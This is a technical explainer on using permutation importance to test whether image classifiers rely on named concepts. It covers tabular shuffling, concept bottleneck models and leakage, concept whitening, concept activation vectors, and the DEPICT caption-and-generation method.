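# Permutation importance for concepts in image classifiers: what a performance drop does and does not show

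## How shuffling a feature tests whether a model uses it

Permutation importance tests which inputs a trained prediction model relies on. An analyst takes data not used in training, shuffles the values of one input among the cases, and measures how much worse the model then predicts. If performance falls, the model was using that input in some way. The method comes from statistics, where data usually sit in tables with a column for each input. Researchers have since applied it to image classifiers, such as programs that sort photographs by scene or chest X-rays by disease. They want to know, for example, whether a scene classifier relies on the chairs in the room, or whether an X-ray classifier relies on the patient's age. Much of the difficulty of using the method on images arises because an image has no column for chairs or age.

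A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "home" or "other scene". A case's label is its correct class. Developers fit the classifier to one set of labelled cases and hold back another, the test set, to see how it performs on new cases. The target model is the classifier the analyst wants to understand. A concept is a property of an image that a person can name, such as the presence of a chair or a patient's age group.

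The simplest measure of performance is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Many classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, and researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for these. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The algorithm for a table

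The procedure needs a trained model and a table with one row per case and one column per feature. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a chapter in the user guide of a Python library for machine learning, gives these steps:

1. Compute the model's score *s* on the intact table.
2. Shuffle the values of column *j* among the rows, leaving all other columns and the labels in place.
3. Compute the score again on the altered table.
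4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *K* times, each time from the intact table, and subtract the average of the new scores from *s*.

With $s_{k,j}$ for the score after the *k*-th shuffle of column *j*, the importance of the feature is

$$i_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}$$

The performance drop is the model's score on the original data minus its average score over repeated shuffles of one feature's column. The same fitted model makes every prediction, without retraining. Shuffling keeps the column's values in their original proportions, unlike deleting the column or filling it with zeros, but it breaks the connection between the column and the rest of the row, including the label. The shuffle is repeated because a single one can, by chance, put many values back in rows much like the ones they came from.

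The guide's example is a regression model for diabetes data with an R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for) of 0.356. Over thirty shuffles of each column, R² drops by an average of 0.204 for one blood measurement, 0.176 for body mass index, 0.088 for blood pressure and 0.056 for sex. These four drops add up to 0.524, which is more than the model's total R², so they can't be read as shares of its performance. The results also depend on the choice of score, since sex passes the guide's threshold (an average drop of more than two standard deviations) with R² but not with percentage error.

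Breiman proposed the procedure in *Random Forests* (2001) for models in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Each tree learns from a random sample of the data, which leaves out some cases. Breiman shuffled one variable among each tree's left-out cases, ran them through the tree, collected the votes of all the trees and reported the percentage by which the error rate rose. One of his data sets recorded how 435 members of Congress voted on 16 issues, with party as the label. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A forest that used only that issue had an error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest that used all 16.

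A percentage rise is a ratio in disguise, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made the ratio their definition. They start from a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse (the error rate is one such number), and define the model reliance of a model *f* on a feature as

$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

Here $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the expected loss on intact data, and $e_{\text{switch}}$ is the expected loss when the feature's value comes from a different, independently drawn case. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles. Breiman's tripled error corresponds to 3. The value can fall below 1 if a model treats a feature as evidence for a class when it is evidence against it, because shuffling the feature then reduces the loss. To estimate $e_{\text{switch}}$, Fisher and colleagues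 average over every possible pairing of one case's feature value with another case's remaining values, whereas Breiman used one random shuffle.

They also give the difference form, $e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}}$, and note that many of their results look similar under either definition. For a single model and a single loss, the two forms rank features identically because $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the same for every feature. Comparisons between models can depend on which form is used. An error that rises from 1% to 5% and an error that rises from 10% to 50% both give a model reliance of 5, but accuracy drops by 4 percentage points in the first case and 40 in the second. The ratio also becomes unstable when a model makes almost no errors before shuffling.

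### A worked example: chairs and lamps

For example, a test set might contain 100 images, 50 of homes and 50 of other scenes. Chairs appear in 45 of the home images and 5 of the others. The target model outputs "home" exactly when the image contains a chair. For now, we assume we can move chairs freely from image to image.

| | Homes, before | Other scenes, before | Homes, after (average) | Other scenes, after (average) |
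|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair (model outputs "home") | 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| No chair (model outputs "other") | 5 | 45 | 25 | 25 |

Before the shuffle the model is right about the 45 homes with a chair and the 45 other scenes without one, so its accuracy is 90%. Half of the images contain a chair. After a shuffle, then, every image has an even chance of containing one, whatever it shows, and the model is right about 25 homes and 25 other scenes on average. Accuracy falls to about 50%, a performance drop of 40 points. Individual shuffles scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the average of a hundred shuffles is good to about half a point. In the ratio form the error rate goes from 10% to 50%, a model reliance of 5. (The all-pairs estimate comes out at 50.4%, since it never hands an image its own value back.)

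Suppose lamps also appear in 45 of the homes and 5 of the other scenes. Someone guessing the label from lamps alone would be right 90 times out of 100, just as with chairs. But the model does not use lamps, so shuffling them changes none of its 100 answers, and the drop is exactly zero every time.

A second model might output "home" exactly when the image contains a lamp. Its accuracy would also be 90%, but shuffling lamps would lower it by 40 points and shuffling chairs would not change it, the reverse of the first model's results. The images and labels are the same in both tests, and the two concepts are equally associated with the label in that data. The results differ because the models differ in reliance, which is the dependence of a particular model's output on a concept.

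Fisher and colleagues prefer "reliance" to "importance" because statisticians use "variable importance" both for inference about the world and for describing what a model needs to predict well. Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *DEPICT*, which adapts permutation importance to images through their captions. They write that the method is of limited use for generating hypotheses about associations in the data, but that if a model relies on only one of two highly correlated features, the method will identify which one. That holds for a table, where one column can be shuffled while the other stays fixed. Correlated features cause other problems, which a later section covers.

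Shuffling a feature is a different test from retraining the model without it. To retrain, an analyst could delete chairs from the data, fit a new model and compare it with the original. In the example, the new model could use lamps instead and reach 90% again, so chairs would look dispensable even though the original model used nothing else. Fisher and colleagues call this quantity algorithm reliance, because it compares two models that share only the fitting procedure. The two tests also gave different impressions when Breiman studied a diabetes data set. Shuffling made the eighth variable appear to be the second most important, but a forest with only the top variable had an error of 29.7%, and retraining with the eighth added reduced this only to 29.4%, because the two variables carried some of the same information.

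Fisher and colleagues try to learn about the world from models by examining many of them at once. Their model class reliance is the range of reliance values among all models of a given kind that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model. If the class contained only the chair model and the lamp model, the range for chairs would run from 1 to 5, which would mean that a good classifier may use chairs or do without them. If even the lowest value in the range were high, every good model in the class would rely on the feature. We would then learn something about the prediction problem itself, which a drop measured on one model cannot establish.

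A zero drop needs some care as well. The developers of scikit-learn warn that a feature with low importance for a bad model could be very important for a good one, and they advise checking the model's score on held-out data first. The chair model shows a further reason for the check. On a test set where chairs appear in 25 homes and 25 other scenes, its accuracy is 50% before the shuffle and about 50% after it. The drop is zero even though the chair decides every answer. The method detects reliance through its effect on performance, and here there was no performance to lose. (How common the concept is in the test set affects the size of the drop too.)

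### Why pixels are the wrong unit

An image reaches the model as a row of numbers, one for each pixel, or three if it is in colour. Shuffling one pixel position across images would not test any particular concept because, unlike a table column, the position can show something different in each image. The centre pixel may fall on a chair leg in one photograph and on a wall in the next. Any drop in performance would also be very small, since a 224 by 224 greyscale image has 50,176 pixels and the value of any one can mostly be predicted from its neighbours.

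In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) applied permutation importance to image patches. They divided images of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. For each position in the grid, they shuffled the patches across a batch of images, so that one image received the patch from the same position in another, and left the rest of each image unchanged. They scored each patch by the change in the model's result, averaging over repeated shuffles to reduce noise.

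A chair in the foreground may cover twenty patches. If one is replaced, the chair is still plainly visible in the other nineteen, and the chair model's answer probably does not change. Each patch can therefore score close to zero even though the model depends entirely on chairs. A patch can also score too high. A square of hotel carpet in the middle of a kitchen window makes a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the model may answer wrongly because of the square's hard edges rather than the loss of what was there before. Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge the general problem that removing or modifying features can change the distribution of the inputs, which confounds the test. Cutting out and exchanging whole chairs would not be much better, because chairs differ in size, angle and position, and the hole left by a chair has to be filled with something. Jabbour and colleagues use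 the pixels of chairs as their example of something that cannot simply be shuffled.

Cedro and Chlebus compared the patch scores with masks that marked the relevant region in each image, such as the animal in a pet photograph or the diseased area in an X-ray. For a mask of n pixels, they took the n highest-scoring pixels and calculated the fraction that fell inside the mask. A random ranking would score, on average, the fraction of the image that the mask covers.

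| Images | Average share of image inside the mask | Patch-shuffling score, range over eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 25.8% to 37.7% |
| Pet photographs | 29.7% | 29.3% to 37.2% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 1.4% | 0.9% to 2.2% |

The COVID-19 scores are clearly above the random level, those for pets are only a little above it, and those for pneumothorax scatter around it. Yet the pneumothorax classifiers reached AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.87, so they were using some information in the images. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that these classifiers may rely on cues outside the marked regions, and also that very small masks may lower the scores. The second explanation deserves weight because the average pneumothorax mask covers 709 pixels, less than the area of three patches, and a grid this coarse could hardly trace it. Even if the first explanation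 is right, a high score for a patch near the edge of the film gives only a location, and an analyst still has to guess which feature there affected the prediction.

### A heatmap for one image and a result for a test set

Most explanations of image classifiers identify locations in the image. *Unveiling the black box* (Muhammad and Bendechache, 2024), a review of explanation methods in medical imaging, distinguishes local explanations, which concern one case, from global ones, which concern the model's behaviour as a whole. The familiar heatmaps are local. Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods, takes the grids of activations in a network's last convolutional layer, weights each grid by how strongly the score for a class responds to it, and overlays the sum on the image as a coloured map.

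For a photograph of a living room, such a map might highlight the corner with the armchair. The viewer learns where the evidence is, but the evidence could be the shape of the chair, its fabric or the rug underneath. To learn whether the same thing happens across a test set, the viewer has to tally the maps one by one, which Jabbour and colleagues say is often intractable when the set is large. The 40-point drop for chairs, by contrast, is a single number for a named concept across all 100 images, but it can't explain why the model got a particular living room wrong.

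Shuffling can produce either kind of result, and Captum's *Feature Permutation*, the documentation of a tool that shuffles pixels or groups of pixels across a batch, describes both. If the analyst's function returns one number for the batch, such as its error rate, the tool produces a single map for all the images. If the function returns one number per image, each image gets its own map, whose values depend on which other image happened to supply the replacement square. The tool shuffles only once unless the analyst asks for more. Both kinds of map are about positions in the image. To measure the drop from shuffling the presence of chairs, the analyst needs a representation of the image in which that presence is a value that can move from one case to another.

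## Shuffling a concept inside the model

An image classifier turns pixels into an answer through a series of layers, each of which computes numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. If one activation stood for the presence of a chair, an analyst could run all the test images up to that layer, put the activations in a table with one row per image, and shuffle the chair column like any other. The remaining layers would then turn the altered rows into answers. This requires access to the inside of the model and an activation that stands only for chairs. In ordinary networks, information about a concept is often scattered over many activations. Researchers designed concept bottleneck models and networks with a concept whitening layer to collect it in one place.

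### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions. For example, on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, the model predicts 112 attributes of the bird and uses them to choose among 200 species. A concept encoder $g$ turns an image $x$ into predicted concepts $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a final stage $f$, often a single layer, turns these into the answer $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$.

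Training requires images that people have labelled with concepts as well as classes. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to do it. Developers can train the two parts independently, fitting $f$ to the true concepts. They can train them in sequence, fitting $f$ to the predictions of a finished encoder. Or they can train both at once by minimising

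$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(g(x), c) + \mathcal{L}_y(f(g(x)), y)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ penalises errors about the concepts, $\mathcal{L}_y$ penalises errors about the label, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. A hard bottleneck passes only a yes or no for each concept to the final stage, while a soft one passes a probability, such as 0.83.

Permutation importance works here with little adaptation. The analyst runs the encoder on every test image and stores its concept predictions in a table with one row per image and one column per concept. The analyst can then shuffle one column at a time, as in any other table, and run only the final stage on the shuffled table.

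The procedure does not require editing or generating images, and it leaves the other concept predictions unchanged. This makes it a useful standard of comparison for methods that work from the images themselves.

The drop measures how much the final stage uses the predicted concept, which may differ from the concept in the picture. In the earlier example, a model that output "home" for images with chairs had an accuracy of 90%, and shuffling chairs lowered it by 40 points. If the encoder were wrong about chairs in a random tenth of the images, accuracy would start at 82% and fall to 50%. The drop would be only 32 points, even though the final stage would depend on the chair column as completely as before. The encoder may also detect chairs from something else, such as a carpet. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites work by Margeloiu and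 colleagues which found that a concept predictor can be accurate without relying only on features of the concept.

Some bottleneck models link their concept predictions, so shuffling one concept can change the others. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) extend a trained model with a module that estimates how the concepts vary together. When a user corrects one concept, the model adjusts the rest to match. If an analyst passed shuffled chair values through the same adjustment, the lamp predictions would change too. To test chairs alone, the analyst has to hold the other concept values constant, shuffle the chair values and run only the final stage.

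### Concept Whitening

Most classifiers have no concept layer. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) proposed a way to reshape a hidden layer so that chosen concepts lie along its axes. Earlier methods looked for concept directions without changing the network, and Chen and colleagues gave geometric reasons why this could fail. For example, if all the activations lie far from the origin, the directions from the origin to the bed activations and to the airplane activations are almost the same, even if the two groups are very different.

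Their module first whitens the layer, which means that it centres, rescales and decorrelates the activations. With $Z$ for a matrix that holds the activations of one sample in each column, μ for the mean of the columns, Σ for their covariance matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, the whitened activations are

$$\psi(Z) = W(Z - \mu \mathbf{1}^T), \qquad W^T W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

Every axis now has mean zero, variance one and no correlation with any other axis. Many matrices $W$ satisfy the condition, because rotating whitened data leaves it white: for any rotation $Q$, the new covariance is $Q^T I Q = I$. The module uses this freedom to align the axes with concepts. Given a set of $n_j$ example images for each concept $c_j$, it looks for the rotation that solves

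$$\max_{q_1,\dots,q_k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j}\, q_j^T\, \psi(Z_{c_j})\, \mathbf{1} \qquad \text{subject to } Q^T Q = I$$

where $q_j$ is the *j*-th column of $Q$. In words, the images of each concept should have as high an average value as possible on their own axis, while all the axes stay perpendicular.

The concept examples can come from a separate data set. Chen and colleagues cropped objects such as beds and airplanes from one collection and trained the classifiers on another, Places365, a set of scene photographs. They replaced one normalisation layer in already trained networks with the new module, then trained for one more pass over the data, adjusting the axes every 20 batches. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 54.5% to 53.9% for an 18-layer network (ResNet18) and from 54.7% to 54.9% for a 50-layer one.

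They then measured the importance of a concept by shuffling the values on its axis across the test images:

$$CI_j = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}^{(j)}}{e_{\text{orig}}}$$

This is the ratio that Fisher and colleagues call model reliance, applied to an axis in a hidden layer, so 1 again means no contribution. The loss can cover all the scene classes or a single one. Chen and colleagues used single classes and the 16th layer, and found that the "airplane" axis scored near 1.0 for bedrooms and much higher for airfields. Other related pairs, such as "book" and library, also scored much higher than unrelated ones.

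These results are encouraging, but they test only whether the scores are plausible. Chen and colleagues picked the pairs because their meanings are related, and nobody had an independent measure of how much the network relied on airplanes to recognise airfields. The scores also describe the network after it was retrained with the new layer, and the original classifier may have relied on concepts differently even if the two are equally accurate.

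The evidence that the module separates concepts is more direct. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones. Among seven concepts in the 18-layer network, the average similarity between images of different concepts was about 0.05 with concept whitening and 0.74 in a standard network. Chen and colleagues also trained a standard network with a penalty for misclassifying the concepts in its hidden layer. The average similarity stayed at about 0.74, so a layer can learn to recognise concepts without separating them.

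Even a well-separated axis may represent something simpler than the concept it is named after. When Chen and colleagues put the module in the second layer, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis generally showed a white or grey object against a blue background. Shuffling that axis would test how much the model relies on this colour pattern. In the 16th layer, the top images did share the intended meaning, so they measured importance there.

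Chen and colleagues also doubted whether full decorrelation was always the right requirement, since concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" might be highly correlated. Perfect detectors of two correlated concepts would themselves be correlated. Whitening rules this out, so at least one of the axes must misrepresent its concept. They suggested grouping correlated concepts by topic, giving each group several axes, and decorrelating only the groups. An analyst could then shuffle a whole group cleanly, but would no longer get separate results for airplanes and sky.

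### When a concept unit carries other information

The bottleneck in a concept bottleneck model is supposed to let only concepts through. Training, however, rewards the encoder for predicting each concept correctly and does not penalise it for packing other information into the same number. Researchers call this leakage. The scenes with chairs show what it can do to a shuffle. Suppose a soft encoder gives each image one of these chair scores:

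| | Home | Other scene |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| No chair | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Every image with a chair scores above 0.5 and every image without one scores below it, so the encoder appears to detect chairs perfectly. A flexible final stage can learn to output "home" for scores of 0.95 and 0.25, and so classify all 100 images correctly. Shuffling the column then lowers accuracy to about 50%, a drop of 50 points, compared with 40 for the model that did rely on chairs. This drop is a false positive for chairs, because removing the chair from a home would only change its score from 0.95 to 0.25, and the model would still output "home".

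Parisini and colleagues measure this kind of leakage with mutual information, $I$, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept *i* is

$$CTL_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. The score is zero if the predicted concept reveals no more about the label than the true concept does. In the example, the true presence of a chair removes 53% of the uncertainty about the label and the leaky score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.47. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true ones do.

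Interconcept leakage can cause the opposite error. If the chair score also contains information about lamps, shuffling the lamp column removes only one of the final stage's two sources of that information. Performance may then barely fall even though the model depends on lamps. Parisini and colleagues note that such leakage gives models redundant pathways, which can keep performance high when individual concept predictions are poor.

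Ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images, with different weights on concept errors (λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01). Both models predicted every concept and every label correctly. The researchers then gave each final stage the true concepts in place of the predicted ones. One model did as well as a final stage trained on the true concepts, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. An analyst with labelled concepts can run the same check before shuffling anything. A large loss of accuracy means that the final stage was using something besides the concepts, but good performance does not rule out leakage.

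In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the design itself is at fault, because a unit could encode the entire image and still predict its concept as required. They left some image properties off the concept list and measured how much of the uncertainty about them the concept units removed, beyond what the true concepts explained. In one data set, MPI3D, the task was to identify an object's shape, and the unlisted properties were its horizontal and vertical positions. The units of a standard bottleneck model removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about horizontal position, which was useful for the task, and 7.4% of the uncertainty about vertical position, which was not.

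Their remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds a training penalty that pulls each unit towards a value determined by its concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the targets are 3 and −3. This discourages variation among images that all contain the concept, since that variation can carry leaked information. The table compares a standard bottleneck model with the minimal version under its strictest penalty. "Leakage" here means the average proportional reduction in uncertainty about unlisted properties that matter to the task.

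| Data set | Leakage, standard | Leakage, minimal | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

The listed concepts in MPI3D and Shapes3D carry little information about the label, so these datasets are severe tests for leakage. The standard models were almost always correct, but most of that accuracy depended on leakage and was lost once the units could carry only their concepts. Shuffling a column in such a standard model could produce a large drop for a concept that hardly helps with the task. On CIFAR-10 the remedy removed very little of the leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely remains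 difficult for images that vary a lot.

A hard bottleneck is a simpler solution. Developers train the two parts independently and round each prediction to yes or no, so the final stage never learns to use the decimals. In the chair example, its input would be only a 1 or a 0, accuracy would be at most 90%, and a drop of 40 points would again reflect the model's use of chairs. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage close to zero in hard models on all the data sets they tried. They also advise checking first how well the true concepts predict the label. Leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed a significant fraction of the concepts, and in 7 of 9 when the final stage was too simple for the task.

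Espinosa Zarlenga objects to treating all leakage as a defect, because concept lists are usually incomplete and a model restricted to them can be too inaccurate to be useful. On this view, some leakage is benign, provided that developers also train the model to answer well when a user supplies the true concepts. This is a reasonable argument for building such a model, and the accuracies in the table support it. However, a performance drop after shuffling still can't be attributed to the concept alone, because the column that the analyst moves from image to image also contains the benign leakage.

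A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage for four designs, each trained once. A standard bottleneck model scored 0.052 and the leakiest design 0.108, while an energy-based variant scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Shuffling can help detect this kind of bypass. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies it to models that have an extra channel beside the concepts. It shuffles all the concepts at once and, separately, the whole extra channel, 100 times each. If accuracy falls more when the extra channel is shuffled, the model depends mainly on information that is not in the concept list.

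### Beards, neckties and overlapping directions

An analyst who can't retrain the target model can still look for a concept as a direction in one of its hidden layers. The usual tool is a concept activation vector, which points from the activations of images without the concept towards those of images with it. To shuffle along such a direction, the analyst takes a vector $v$ of length one, computes each image's position along it, $a = v^T z$, and replaces this with the position $a'$ of another image:

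$$z' = z + (a' - a)\,v$$

The later layers then process $z'$. If a second concept has the direction $w$, also of length one, the same step moves the image along $w$ by $(a' - a)\,v^T w$, where $v^T w$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions. The second concept is unchanged only if the directions are perpendicular. Jabbour and colleagues set the same condition for generated images, where altering one concept can also alter others. They say the result cannot be trusted if shuffling changes another concept too.

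*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari et al., 2025) gives an example from CelebA, a data set of labelled celebrity photographs. "Beard" and "necktie" often occur together because both are common in pictures of men, and the vectors for the two concepts point in similar directions. Adding a necktie to a generated face with a standard concept vector could also add a moustache. Shuffling along the necktie direction would therefore exchange some information about facial hair between images, so a classifier that ignored neckties could still perform worse.

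The overlap can come from the images used to estimate the vectors rather than from the network. Erogullari and colleagues use baseline vectors that, for a yes-or-no concept, are proportional to the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Suppose a network represents beards and neckties along two perpendicular directions, $B$ and $N$, of equal strength. Half the people have a beard and half wear a necktie, but 75% of the people with neckties have beards, against 25% of the others. The average difference between people with and without neckties is then $N + 0.5B$, because the first group also has more beards. For beards it is $B + 0.5N$. These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 1/1.25, or 0.8, although the true directions have a similarity of zero. Estimating the vectors on images where the same share of people have beards in both necktie groups would remove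 this overlap. It would not remove overlap between the directions the network itself uses to store the two concepts.

Erogullari and colleagues instead estimate all the vectors together and add a penalty for directions that are not perpendicular:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CAV} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^T - I\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CAV}$ measures how poorly the vectors fit their own concepts, the rows of $C$ are the vectors, and α sets the weight of the penalty. With α at zero, the vectors keep their overlap. A very large α makes them perpendicular, but they may no longer track the concepts. In tests with two networks on CelebA and on artificial birds whose beaks and tails were deliberately correlated, the vectors became almost or completely perpendicular, and the AUROC for detecting each concept stayed largely as high as before. This is encouraging, but neither perpendicularity nor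 a high AUROC proves that a vector isolates its concept. Many pairs of directions are perpendicular, and where beards and neckties occur together, a direction that mixes them can still detect neckties well.

A misleading direction can make a model appear to use a concept it never encountered in training. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artifact, then tested it on images in which the artifact was correlated with melanoma. As the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a standard detector fitted to the model's last layers attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the artifact. Their own method, which accounts for the other concepts and the diagnosis, attributed less than 1% to it. They also found that the artifact was detectable in the classifier's early layers but not in the last five.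 Shuffling has an advantage over detection here, because a clean shuffle in an early layer would cause no drop if later layers discarded the information. But a direction fitted to data in which the artifact and melanoma almost always occur together would probably capture signs of melanoma too, so shuffling along it could lower performance even if the classifier ignored the artifact.

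## Shuffling a concept in captions and generating new images

An analyst often cannot see inside the target model, for example when a company sells a classifier's answers but keeps its parameters private. Jabbour and colleagues developed DEPICT for such models and presented it at the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV). The analyst describes each test image in a caption, shuffles one concept across the captions, and uses a diffusion model to turn the captions into new images. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, here guided by the caption. The target model then classifies the new images, and the analyst needs only its answers.

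### From concept labels to a performance drop

The analyst starts with *N* test images $x_i$ and their class labels $y_i$. With *f* for the target model and *g* for the image generator, the procedure is as follows:

1. Label each image with its concepts. The result is a row $c_i$ of ones and zeros, one for each concept on the list.
2. Write each row as a caption.
3. Generate an image $g(c_i)$ from each caption. These images form the reference set.
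4. Shuffle concept *j* across the captions, leaving the other concepts and the class labels in place. The altered rows are $c_i^{(j)}$.
5. Generate an image from each altered caption.
6. Run the target model on both sets and score its answers against the original class labels.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 *P* times and average the scores of the shuffled sets.

If $L$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the accuracies on the reference set and on a shuffled set are

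$$a' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(g(c_i))\big), \qquad a_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(g(c_i^{(j)}))\big)$$

and the performance drop for concept *j* is

$$a' - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} a_{j,p}$$

where $a_{j,p}$ is the accuracy after the *p*-th shuffle. Jabbour and colleagues report drops in AUROC, which compares cases with each other and so has to come from the whole set at once. They used 25 shuffles per concept for photographs and 500 for simple pictures of coloured shapes.

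Jabbour and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. They replaced COCO's own captions, which are ordinary sentences, with lists of the objects in each image. The caption for a photograph of two people and a couch, for example, became "2 person, 1 couch". The table shows that caption and three invented ones before and after a single shuffle of couches.

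| Image | Class label | Original caption | Caption after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Home | 2 person, 1 couch | 2 person |
| B | Other scene | 1 person, 1 laptop | 1 person, 1 laptop, 1 couch |
| C | Home | 1 couch, 1 tv | 1 couch, 1 tv |
| D | Other scene | 3 person, 1 book | 3 person, 1 book |

Image A takes the couch entry of image B, which has no couch. The generator so draws A as two people with a couch for the reference set and two people without one for the shuffled set, and the correct answer is "home" both times. Image C takes A's original couch entry, so its caption doesn't change. A target model that outputs "home" whenever it detects a couch is right about all four reference images. After the shuffle it is wrong about A and B, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

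The generator draws a new scene from the list instead of editing the original photograph, so both sets lack the original room's wallpaper and lighting. If every image starts from fresh noise, even the two versions of C will show different couches in different rooms. These differences are unrelated to the class label and tend to average out over many images and shuffles. But if the analyst generates the reference set only once, a reference accuracy that is one point too high by chance makes every concept's drop one point too large.

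Other researchers have used generative models to find changes to an image that alter a classifier's prediction. DEPICT instead measures the drop in performance, which can be zero even when predictions change. For example, if removing a couch makes two correct answers wrong and two wrong answers correct, four predictions have changed but accuracy stays the same.

### Why the baseline comes from generated images

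The target model also has a score on the real photographs, $a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(y_i, f(x_i))$. An analyst who subtracted the shuffled score from this one would combine two effects:

$$a - a_j = (a - a') + (a' - a_j)$$

The first bracket is the drop in performance from replacing photographs with generated images, which is the same for every concept. The second is the effect of the shuffle. One of Jabbour and colleagues' scene classifiers, which recognised homes and hotels, had an AUROC of 0.87 on photographs and 0.78 on images generated from the unshuffled captions. If the drop were measured from the photographs, a concept that this classifier never used would still show a drop of 0.09. Every concept would therefore appear to matter, although their ranking would stay the same.

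### Three assumptions and how to test them

Subtracting the generated baseline removes the average performance drop caused by using generated images. It does not ensure that the images match their captions, or that only the shuffled concept changed. Jabbour and colleagues therefore make three assumptions, which they call permutable concepts, effective generation and independent permutation.

The method requires permutable concepts, which means the captions must contain the relevant concepts in a form that the analyst can shuffle. A list of objects works because each concept has its own entry. In a sentence, other words can hint at a concept even after it is removed. For example, if the analyst deletes "couch" from "a cat asleep on the couch among the cushions", the cushions still suggest one. The analyst can check that each concept has a label and that no other words in the caption give away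 its old value. The list must also include the concepts that the target model is likely to use, since the method gives no result for a concept outside it.

**Effective generation.** The target model must classify generated images about as well as real ones. The main test is the difference $a - a'$. If it is small, the analyst uses a concept classifier, a separate model that detects which concepts an image contains, to look for finer problems. This classifier should detect each concept about as well in the generated images as in the photographs.

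Six of the scene classifiers in the COCO study were free to use any combination of 15 objects. Their AUROCs were:

| Scene | Photographs | Generated images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Cultural | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Home or hotel | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Shopping and dining | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Sports and leisure | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Transportation | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

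Jabbour and colleagues count three of the six as passing, which fits a limit of 0.10. They were less strict with the coloured shapes, accepting differences of up to 0.12 because, they write, all the AUROCs were above 0.88. But according to their supplement, about a quarter of the target models had AUROCs of 0.84 or lower on generated shapes. The method has no agreed limit, and an analyst should report the difference along with the drops.

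The concept classifier lost no more than 0.03 on any of the 15 objects in the same scenes, so the generator drew the objects recognisably. The target models probably lost performance because a list of objects does not determine a scene. "2 person, 1 couch" could describe a living room, a waiting room or an office lobby, but the class label still comes from the original photograph.

The test also covers concepts that the analyst does not plan to shuffle. Suppose the generator draws lamps badly but the target model performs as well as before. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that in such a case the model must not rely on the badly drawn concept, and that the analyst can go ahead. This conclusion is a little too strong, because a model could use lamps in photographs and still do well without them if couches and beds provided the same information. The analyst can still test couches on these images,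 but can't rule out that the model uses lamps.

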